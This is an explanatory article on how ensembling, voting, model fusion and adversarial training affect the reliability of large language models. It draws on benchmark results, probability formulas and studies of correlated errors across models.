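# Ensembling and adversarial training as reliability measures for large language models

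## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and continues the text a user gives it. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service agents run on such models. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and they can change from one try to the next. Reliability is how dependably a system gives acceptable outputs across repeated tries, reworded inputs and unusual conditions. Ensembling and adversarial training are two ways to improve reliability that predate today's language models, and they address different kinds of failure. Ensembling combines several answers, from one model or from many, so that separate mistakes cancel out. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains the model to handle them correctly.

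### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. If the only two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2, and roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

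Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same question. At that setting it should always take the most likely token, so its answers should be identical, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one large open-weight model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

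Rounding causes the variation between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. On a shared server, the order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the system ran more slowly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, so rounding mostly affects choices that were already close.

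*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates randomness by design, which comes from sampling, from randomness that the computing system introduces. An operator can remove both, with some tradeoffs. The model then gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but that answer may be wrong, and it may still change when someone rephrases the question.

### Average error and consistency

Most benchmarks report an average error rate, which is the share of wrong outputs across a whole test set, counting every error equally. Consistency is a separate measure of whether the model gets the same question right on every try and in every wording.

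A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same when questions are reworded, even if its results on many individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with sampling switched off, on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, after discarding paraphrases that had drifted in meaning. Average accuracy typically moved by five percentage points or less. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording (correct or incorrect) differed from the most common verdict across all wordings. With GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, about 16% of individual verdicts changed, but accuracy by the most common verdict was within half a point of the original score because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

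Those models belong to the GPT-4.1 generation or earlier. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google team built a benchmark of questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each original question has three variants, which change names, the order of clauses or the visual layout but not the task or its difficulty. An original question qualified only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people solved it. The benchmark has 136 of these four-question families, or 544 prompts, and 18 models answered every prompt six times.

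The single-try score is the share of answers that are correct. The consistent score is much stricter. If a model got c of its six tries right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One miss in six cuts this chance to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying these chances across the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all sixteen answers are right.

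| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all sixteen answers in a family must be correct. The gap widens partly because errors compound, but compounding alone would have lowered scores more. If Gemini 4 Neon's mistakes had fallen at random over its answers, it would have gotten all sixteen right in about 59% of families (0.968 to the sixteenth power). It got all sixteen right in 85.8% of families, because mistakes cluster on particular prompts. Kelly and colleagues traced roughly half of the shortfall, on average over the models,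 to prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to prompts it got right on only some tries.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In 83 of the 122 prompt families where two or more models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed answers. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so these errors are overrepresented, but by less than the 73% alone suggests. The causes were assigned by a language model that was itself being tested, though a second model from another company produced a similar figure of 72%. Longer reasoning does little to reduce such errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its consistent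 score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

These figures don't show how often models get everyday questions wrong, because the team kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed. It is also unclear whether people would meet this standard. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the first questions correctly, but they had only one attempt at each, not sixteen in a row.

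### Failures that cost more than others

An error count rises by one whether a model miscounts a mug or deletes a database. A high-stakes failure is an output so harmful that a single occurrence in deployment is unacceptable. Its probability is a third quantity, which can't be inferred from the other two. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary file-management agents (an agent is a model that acts through software tools). Both complete 80% of their tasks, but the first misnames a folder when it fails, while the second sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

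There is some evidence that models with the same error rate can differ in how serious their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the errors of 21 open-weight models on a scale that runs up to 4, from slight imprecision to confident invention. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6% on a set of questions that included deliberate traps. Among the more serious errors, the number at or above a given severity fell by a factor of about 4.5 with each additional point for DeepSeek, and about 13 for Ministral. These factors are rough because the automated judges used for grading agreed with one another only moderately.

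Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures among them:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness: how much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the instructions.
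- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

Consistency has a narrower meaning here than in *Humanity's First Exam*. If p is the share of runs on which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1. The measure deliberately ignores accuracy because people can at least learn the limits of an agent that always fails the same tasks.

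The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but they remained inconsistent from run to run. On the research tasks, they were no better than older models at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to approach a task.

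The customer-service half of this evidence comes from only 26 tasks, and newer models have since overtaken the most recent ones in the study. *Humanity's First Exam* reports faster improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen answers right in 49.7% of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. However, that score rises with accuracy, which the Princeton measures try to factor out. The two findings are compatible because better models fail less often, but their remaining failures are about as hard to predict as before.

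Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average score.

### Why scale matters

Even a 1% failure rate is far above what other industries tolerate. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Language models need similarly low failure rates because people use them so much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as Q × p, where Q is the number of queries and p is the probability of failure on each. A model that is right 99.999% of the time would fail about 1,000 times over 100 million answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from a volume of billions of queries a day. At one billion,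 the same model would fail about 10,000 times a day.

A test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing a failure this rare. Even the 58,752 answers that the 18 models gave for *Humanity's First Exam* would, more likely than not, contain no such failure. Estimating rates this low takes special statistical methods.

The value of p in the formula also depends on what counts as a failure. In the stress tests, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. The forecast for each model therefore depends on whether gibberish and missing refusals count as failures.

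The other choice is which inputs to average over. Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble those the model met in training and testing, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A failure rate from a test set applies to in-distribution inputs. It may be a poor guide to how the model handles a request, language or tool that nobody thought to include. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can yet write down those conditions for agents, because users may send them anything.

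### What each method was meant to solve

An ensemble combines several answers, either from different models or from one model sampled repeatedly. Self-consistency, for example, samples one model several times on the same question and takes the most common answer, which has brought large gains on mathematics benchmarks, according to *Stochastic CHAOS*. Voting is meant to correct scattered mistakes. If a model gets a sum right on five tries out of six, its one wrong answer will rarely win the vote, but if it makes the same mistake on all six, voting can't correct it. Asking the same model again could therefore fix at most half of the shortfall in *Humanity's First Exam*, the half that varies between tries.

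Voting can also combine a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but averaged 89.7% over all the wordings. Taking the most common answer across the wordings raised accuracy to 93.6%, which recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the original wording.

Adversarial training addresses failures that are usually too rare to appear in ordinary training data. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary inputs will probably not appear among 10,000 training examples, so training on those examples is unlikely to correct it. An adversarial example is an input deliberately found or built to make the model fail. People or programs search for such inputs, developers train the model on them with the correct responses, and the search begins again on the new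 version. A deliberate search can supply hundreds of examples of a failure that would almost never appear by chance. Researchers therefore tried the method on a high-stakes task, training a classifier to catch every passage of text that described an injury. The method's weakness is that the model trains only on failures the search has found.

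## How are several answers combined into one?

### Sampling one model repeatedly

Self-consistency is the simplest of these methods because it needs only one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Researchers had usually taken one response at temperature zero. The Google team instead sampled 40 responses at a higher temperature and chose the most common final answer.

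One test question for self-consistency describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM model answered 40 miles. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Self-consistency relies on sound reasoning reaching the same answer by different routes, and on mistakes tending to produce different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

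Self-consistency requires no extra training and no answer key, but a program must be able to tell when two answers match. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays.

Forty samples also cost roughly forty times as much as one. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy usually levels off quickly, and advised starting with five or ten. Stronger models make fewer errors for extra samples to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the token cost. Loo considers the gain not worth the cost. The error rate still fell by four-fifths, which might justify the cost where errors are expensive, although the change amounts to eight problems at most.

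### Voting until one answer is far enough ahead

Easy questions need fewer samples than hard ones, so a system can save money by sampling only until the result is clear. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used first-to-ahead-by-k voting, in which the system draws answers one at a time and stops when one has k more votes than any other.

The chance that this rule picks the right answer has a simple formula under two assumptions: the samples are independent, each being right with probability p, and there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Its probability is the original's multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k, because it has k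 more wrong votes and k fewer right ones. Every sequence that the right answer wins has one such mirror image, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a million for k = 3 and one in 100 million for k = 4. The chance of completing a million steps without error is the chance of one correct decision raised to the millionth power, or about 36% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 4. A decision takes roughly k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 3.1 for k = 3 and 4.1 for k = 4, so the larger margin requires only about a third more votes. Without voting, the same model would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error.

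Meyerson and colleagues tried the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system decided each move separately, using votes from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a procedure for solving the puzzle. The model's error rate on a single move was around one in 1,000, low enough to use k = 3. The system also discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were wrong more often. It completed the puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 votes.

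The model carried out a known procedure rather than discovering one, and a short conventional program could solve the same puzzle. The formula assumes that all wrong votes go to a single answer, which is pessimistic because wrong votes split among several answers are easier to beat. It also assumes that the votes are independent, which is optimistic. In a preliminary test, the team ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, when overlong and malformed responses were counted, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict.

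The rule fails when a model is wrong more than half the time on a particular step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied it with k = 3 to Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces must swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the largest needs only 195 moves. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model usually gave the same wrong answer. More samples then "only reinforce the wrong vote" (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026). Pushkin and Abbé solved 76% of the largest puzzles by having the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its first votes disagreed, and pooling the predictions that overlapped.

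### Votes across different models

A vote across models takes one answer from each. Models with different training may fail on different questions, but in a plain majority vote a poor model counts as much as a good one. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 1,560 questions, all multiple-choice except for 120 from GSM8K. The models' individual accuracy ranged from 24.4% to 75.0%. Their majority vote scored 63.0%, twelve percentage points below the best model.

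A weighted vote counts better models' answers more heavily, and the weights can be derived from probability theory. Suppose a question has one right answer and m wrong ones, and the models err independently. Each model is right with its own probability a, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the m wrong answers. If a particular candidate answer is right, the probability of the observed votes is a product with a factor of a for each model that chose the candidate and (1 − a)/m for each model that did not.

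To compare candidates, divide each product by the product of (1 − a)/m over all the models, which is the same for every candidate. What remains is a factor of a × m/(1 − a) for each model that chose the candidate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable answer is the one whose supporters have the largest total weight, where each model's weight is

w = log(a × m/(1 − a)).

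With two possible answers, m is 1 and the weight is the logarithm of the odds that the model is right. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. One that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The stronger model therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones, but not six. A model that guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one that does worse than guessing has a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

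The usual way to find *a* is to test each model on questions with known answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call the resulting rule Optimal Weight. It scored 73.0% with the nine small models, ten points higher than the plain vote.

Rozza and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy, a, without an answer key, using only the agreement between models. Their procedure, called expectation maximisation, starts by assuming that every model is right 60% of the time. It then calculates how probable each candidate answer is, given which models chose it. Next, it resets each model's accuracy to the average probability of the answers that model gave, and it repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. A model that often agrees with other highly rated models gets a high weight. The resulting vote scored 72.3%, almost as high as the version that used an answer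 key.

Agreement alone can also mislead. When the team started the procedure at 30% instead of 60%, it gave the strongest models negative weights, and accuracy fell to about 9%. By the procedure's own measure, these weights fit the pattern of votes better than the useful ones did. An operator could detect such a failure without an answer key, because the weighted vote would rarely match the plain one.

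Giving more weight to the samples in which a single model appears more confident has been less successful. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's samples by length-adjusted probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared seven confidence-based schemes with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was a statistically significant improvement, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

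### Averaging the answer distributions

A vote counts only each model's first choice. Suppose two models give answer A a probability of 55% and answer B 45%, while a third gives A 5% and B 95%. A vote picks A by two to one, but averaging the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool, favors B by 62% to 38%. An average can also select an answer that no model ranked first.

Averaging requires a probability for each answer. For a multiple-choice question, a model computes the probabilities of the option letters in a single step, so the extra information is nearly free for anyone who can read them. For other questions, the system has to sample each model several times and count the answers. Rozza and colleagues used eight samples per model, and separated the effect of averaging from the effects of weighting and extra sampling:

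| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from an answer key | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight samples | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Full distribution of eight samples | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Keeping the distributions raised accuracy from 63.0% to 71.4%, and weighting the models by agreement added another 5.5 points. Reducing the extra samples to their most common answer left accuracy at 63.1%, so the extra samples were not the reason for the first gain.

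The full system beat the best single model by about two points. Four-fifths of that margin came from the 120 GSM8K problems, on which the best model overall was weak and another model was strong. On the two largest sets of questions, which made up three-quarters of the test, the system only matched the best model. It also used about seven times as much computation, measured by the number of parameters active per question. Its probabilities were badly overconfident, averaging 99.1% for the chosen answers when only 76.9% of them were right. They would need correction before anyone used them to decide when to trust the system.

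### Combining models token by token

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) classifies ensembles by whether the models are combined before, during or after they write their answers. Voting and averaging over answers happen after. In token-level fusion, which happens during writing, the system averages the models' probabilities for each next token before picking one, and all the models continue from the same text.

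Averaging is difficult when models come from different developers, because they divide text into different tokens. One model may have a single token for "Sofia", while another splits it into "So" and "fia". Before averaging, the system must match each token in one vocabulary to a token in the other, and some matches will be wrong.

*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models were partway through the word "epinephrine". After "epineph", the main model's next token was "r" and the other model's was "rine". The matching procedure paired "rine" with a different token that begins a new word with r, which the combined system chose, getting the answer wrong.

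The CORE method reduces the influence of suspicious token matches. After matching tokens, it compares the probability each assisting model gives a token with the average over all the models. If the difference is d, CORE multiplies that model's probability by exp(−d/0.5), so a difference of 0.05 leaves 90% of it and a difference of 0.5 leaves 37%. CORE also gives more weight overall to models that are confident and close to the average.

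Zeng and colleagues added CORE to four existing fusion methods and tested them on six benchmarks. Average scores rose by 1.3 points when the methods combined the two best models for each task, and by 2.8 when they combined the best three. The three-model gain was 6.4 points for a method that matches tokens by spelling but only 0.5 for one that learns the matches, so CORE helps most where the matching is crude. In 17 cases, it repaired a combination that had scored below its best member. CORE needs the models' internal token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial services.

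Even with correct matching, if the system picks "So" as the next token, a model that normally writes "Sofia" as one token must continue from a fragment it has rarely seen in training, and may produce nonsense. These errors build up in a long answer. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) found that two models scored 72.4% and 74.8% on MATH-500 separately, but only 59.6% when a standard method combined them at every token.

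Their alternative, SAFE, has one model draft a few tokens and the others check them. It fuses probabilities only where the text so far ends at a token boundary for every model and the other models do not sufficiently support the drafted token. This raised the score to 77.6%. Checking also saves time because a model can check several drafted tokens at once but must write tokens one by one.

### Choosing one model instead

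A router sends each question to the one model that seems most likely to answer it well. *RouterEval* (2025) points out that this saves computation because the other models never run. A router is not strictly an ensemble, since only one model answers. Developers usually train the router on records of which models answered which questions correctly, or on human preferences between answers.

Routing can be hard to beat when models have clear specialities. In the test by Rozza and colleagues, sending all the questions from each source to the model that did best on that source scored 76.3% with only one small model per question, close to the 76.9% of the full nine-model system. The comparison somewhat favours routing, because the best model for each source was chosen using the answers to the same questions.

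A cascade starts with a cheap model and calls a more expensive one only if the first answer seems unreliable. FrugalGPT, for example, arranges models in order of cost, while AutoMix has the smaller model check its own answer. If a large model costs 20 times as much as a small one, and the small model's answer passes the check on 80% of questions, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units plus the cost of checking, compared with 20 units for always using the large model. A cascade needs a good check, because a wrong answer that passes never reaches the large model.

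### Models that read each other's answers

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. Mixture-of-Agents instead passes the answers to an aggregator, a model that writes a single response based on all of them. LLM-Blender compares the answers in pairs to rank them, then merges the best ones. These designs can handle essays and other open-ended text, where counting identical answers is impossible.

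These methods take a lot of computation. Three models that each answer once and revise twice make nine calls, and the later calls are longer because each model must read the others' answers. Yun and colleagues note that merging several responses remains difficult, and that resampling the best model sometimes works better than mixing different ones. An aggregator can also introduce errors. When Loo used one instead of a vote count with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly once the aggregator had more than 15 responses to compare. In a debate, the final answers are no longer independent, because a model may adopt a persuasive mistake from another model's answer.

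## When does voting lower the error rate?

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the jury, approaching certainty.

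If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time and makes about half as many errors as a single voter. With five such voters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%. Voting increases errors when the voters are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong.

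When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if it gets more than any other. Independence between voters is harder to arrange. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that it conflicts with the other requirement, competence. People who learn from the same good sources become more accurate, but they also pick up the same mistakes. Language models are in a similar position because their developers train them on overlapping text.

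### Votes that are not independent

Error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which two models, or two samples from one model, are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. To see its effect on a vote, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each of N voters has a score with variance σ² and that every pair of voters has the same correlation ρ. The share of wrong votes is the sum of the scores divided by N. Its variance has N terms of σ², one for each voter, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by N²:

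variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Independent voters would give σ²/N. The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters that would have the same variance as the correlated ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for samples of people who resemble one another. With 15 voters and ρ = 0.4, it gives 15/6.6, or about 2.3 effective voters. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, so adding a thousand more voters would barely increase it.

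The error rate of a vote has a floor for the same reason. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated it for a simple model of shared difficulty. Each language model has a hidden score on each question, √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ. U is the same for every model and represents how favorable the question is to all of them, while ξ is separate for each model. Both follow a standard bell curve. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, set so that the model has the right overall error rate, e. When the number of models is unlimited, the separate parts cancel out, but the vote still fails whenever U is low enough. This happens with probability

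Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If each model errs 20% of the time, the floor is 0.4% for ρ = 0.1, 9% for ρ = 0.4 and 17% for ρ = 0.8. In this model, no other way of combining the votes can do better. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between hidden scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.

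### Easy and hard questions

Samples from one model can be correlated even though no sample influences another, because they are all drawn on the same questions and some questions are harder for the model than others.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. Each sample is right with probability 0.9 on easy questions, which make up 90% of the total, and with probability 0.3 on the remaining hard ones. A single sample is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. With unlimited samples, the vote is always right on the easy questions, where most samples are right, and always wrong on the hard ones, where most are wrong, so its accuracy is 90%.

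| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 91.0% |
| 15 | 100.0% | 5.0% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Voting cuts the average error rate from 16% to 10%, but accuracy on the hard tenth of the questions falls from 30% to zero. Overall accuracy peaks at seven samples. Beyond that, more samples barely improve accuracy on the easy questions and keep lowering it on the hard ones. If mistakes on the hard questions did the most harm, voting would increase the harm while raising the benchmark score.

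*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) proves in general that voting over repeated samples moves a model's accuracy toward the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. The correlation between samples, ρ, equals the variance of the success probability across questions divided by a(1 − a), where a is average accuracy. In the example this is 0.0324/0.1344, or 0.24. The paper also shows that, for questions with two possible answers, voting over unlimited samples can change accuracy by at most 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). If a model is right half the time and ρ is 0.93, voting can raise accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

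They found high correlations of this kind in experiments on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using up to 30 samples per question. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation between samples of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 samples were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. On GSM8K, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right on 54.4% of the problems. Yet increasing the number of votes from 2 to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

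These results are very different from the 18-point gain that self-consistency brought to PaLM on the same benchmark. The prompts explain much of the difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič told the models to answer before reasoning, so most could not reach the same answer through different lines of reasoning. Two models reasoned first anyway. Their samples were less correlated, and voting over 30 samples raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most a point in either direction. Raising the temperature did not have the same benefit. It made one model's answers more varied, but the additional variety was spread across wrong answers, and voting was no more accurate.

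A model judge can recover some of the correct answers that majority voting discards. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines questions on which the majority was wrong but at least one answer was right. Its system finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge and has a model judge which continuation is better supported. The system recovered 65% of such questions on GSM8K and was about three points more accurate than voting overall. The models were small, and such a judge can only choose among the answers it is given.

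### How often different models make the same mistake

The benefit of combining different models, rather than resampling one, depends on how often they fail together.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice, with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

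Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. On the Stanford leaderboard, a shared developer added about 2 points to the agreement rate, while the rate rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them, much as one would expect from Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument. Similarity can also be hard to guess from the outside. Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

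Two models can easily exceed the agreement expected from random choice, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. The agreement rate also does not measure how often both models are wrong at the same time, which matters more for a vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators gave. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so nine votes had the effect of 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). An unlimited number of similar models would have the effect of about 2.6. Two other sets of language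 questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a test of choosing the better of two chatbot responses gave 1.99.

The panel labelled 72.0% of the items correctly, and its best judge 71.8%. On the two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if its judges had made the same kinds of errors independently. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the score by only 0.2 points. Weighting does little when models make the same mistakes and are about equally accurate, and these judges ranged only from 64% to 72%. It helped Rozza and colleagues far more, but their models differed widely in accuracy.

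All nine judges on the panel gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong. The 29 are synchronized failures, in which every member of an ensemble chooses the same wrong answer, and an operator can't tell them from correct decisions by looking at the votes. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so an operator would at least have seen that they disagreed.

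Many of these items were ambiguous, and some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. But ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, because nine votes were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason before answering made the different models' errors more correlated, raising ρ from 0.39 to 0.46. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's mostly mathematical tests, however, reasoning was associated with more varied samples from single models, so it doesn't always increase correlation.

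### Questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every member of an ensemble gets wrong. Any method that picks one member's answer, such as a majority vote, a router or a cascade, also gets those questions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. An aggregator that writes a new answer, or a system that combines models token by token, could in principle exceed this limit.

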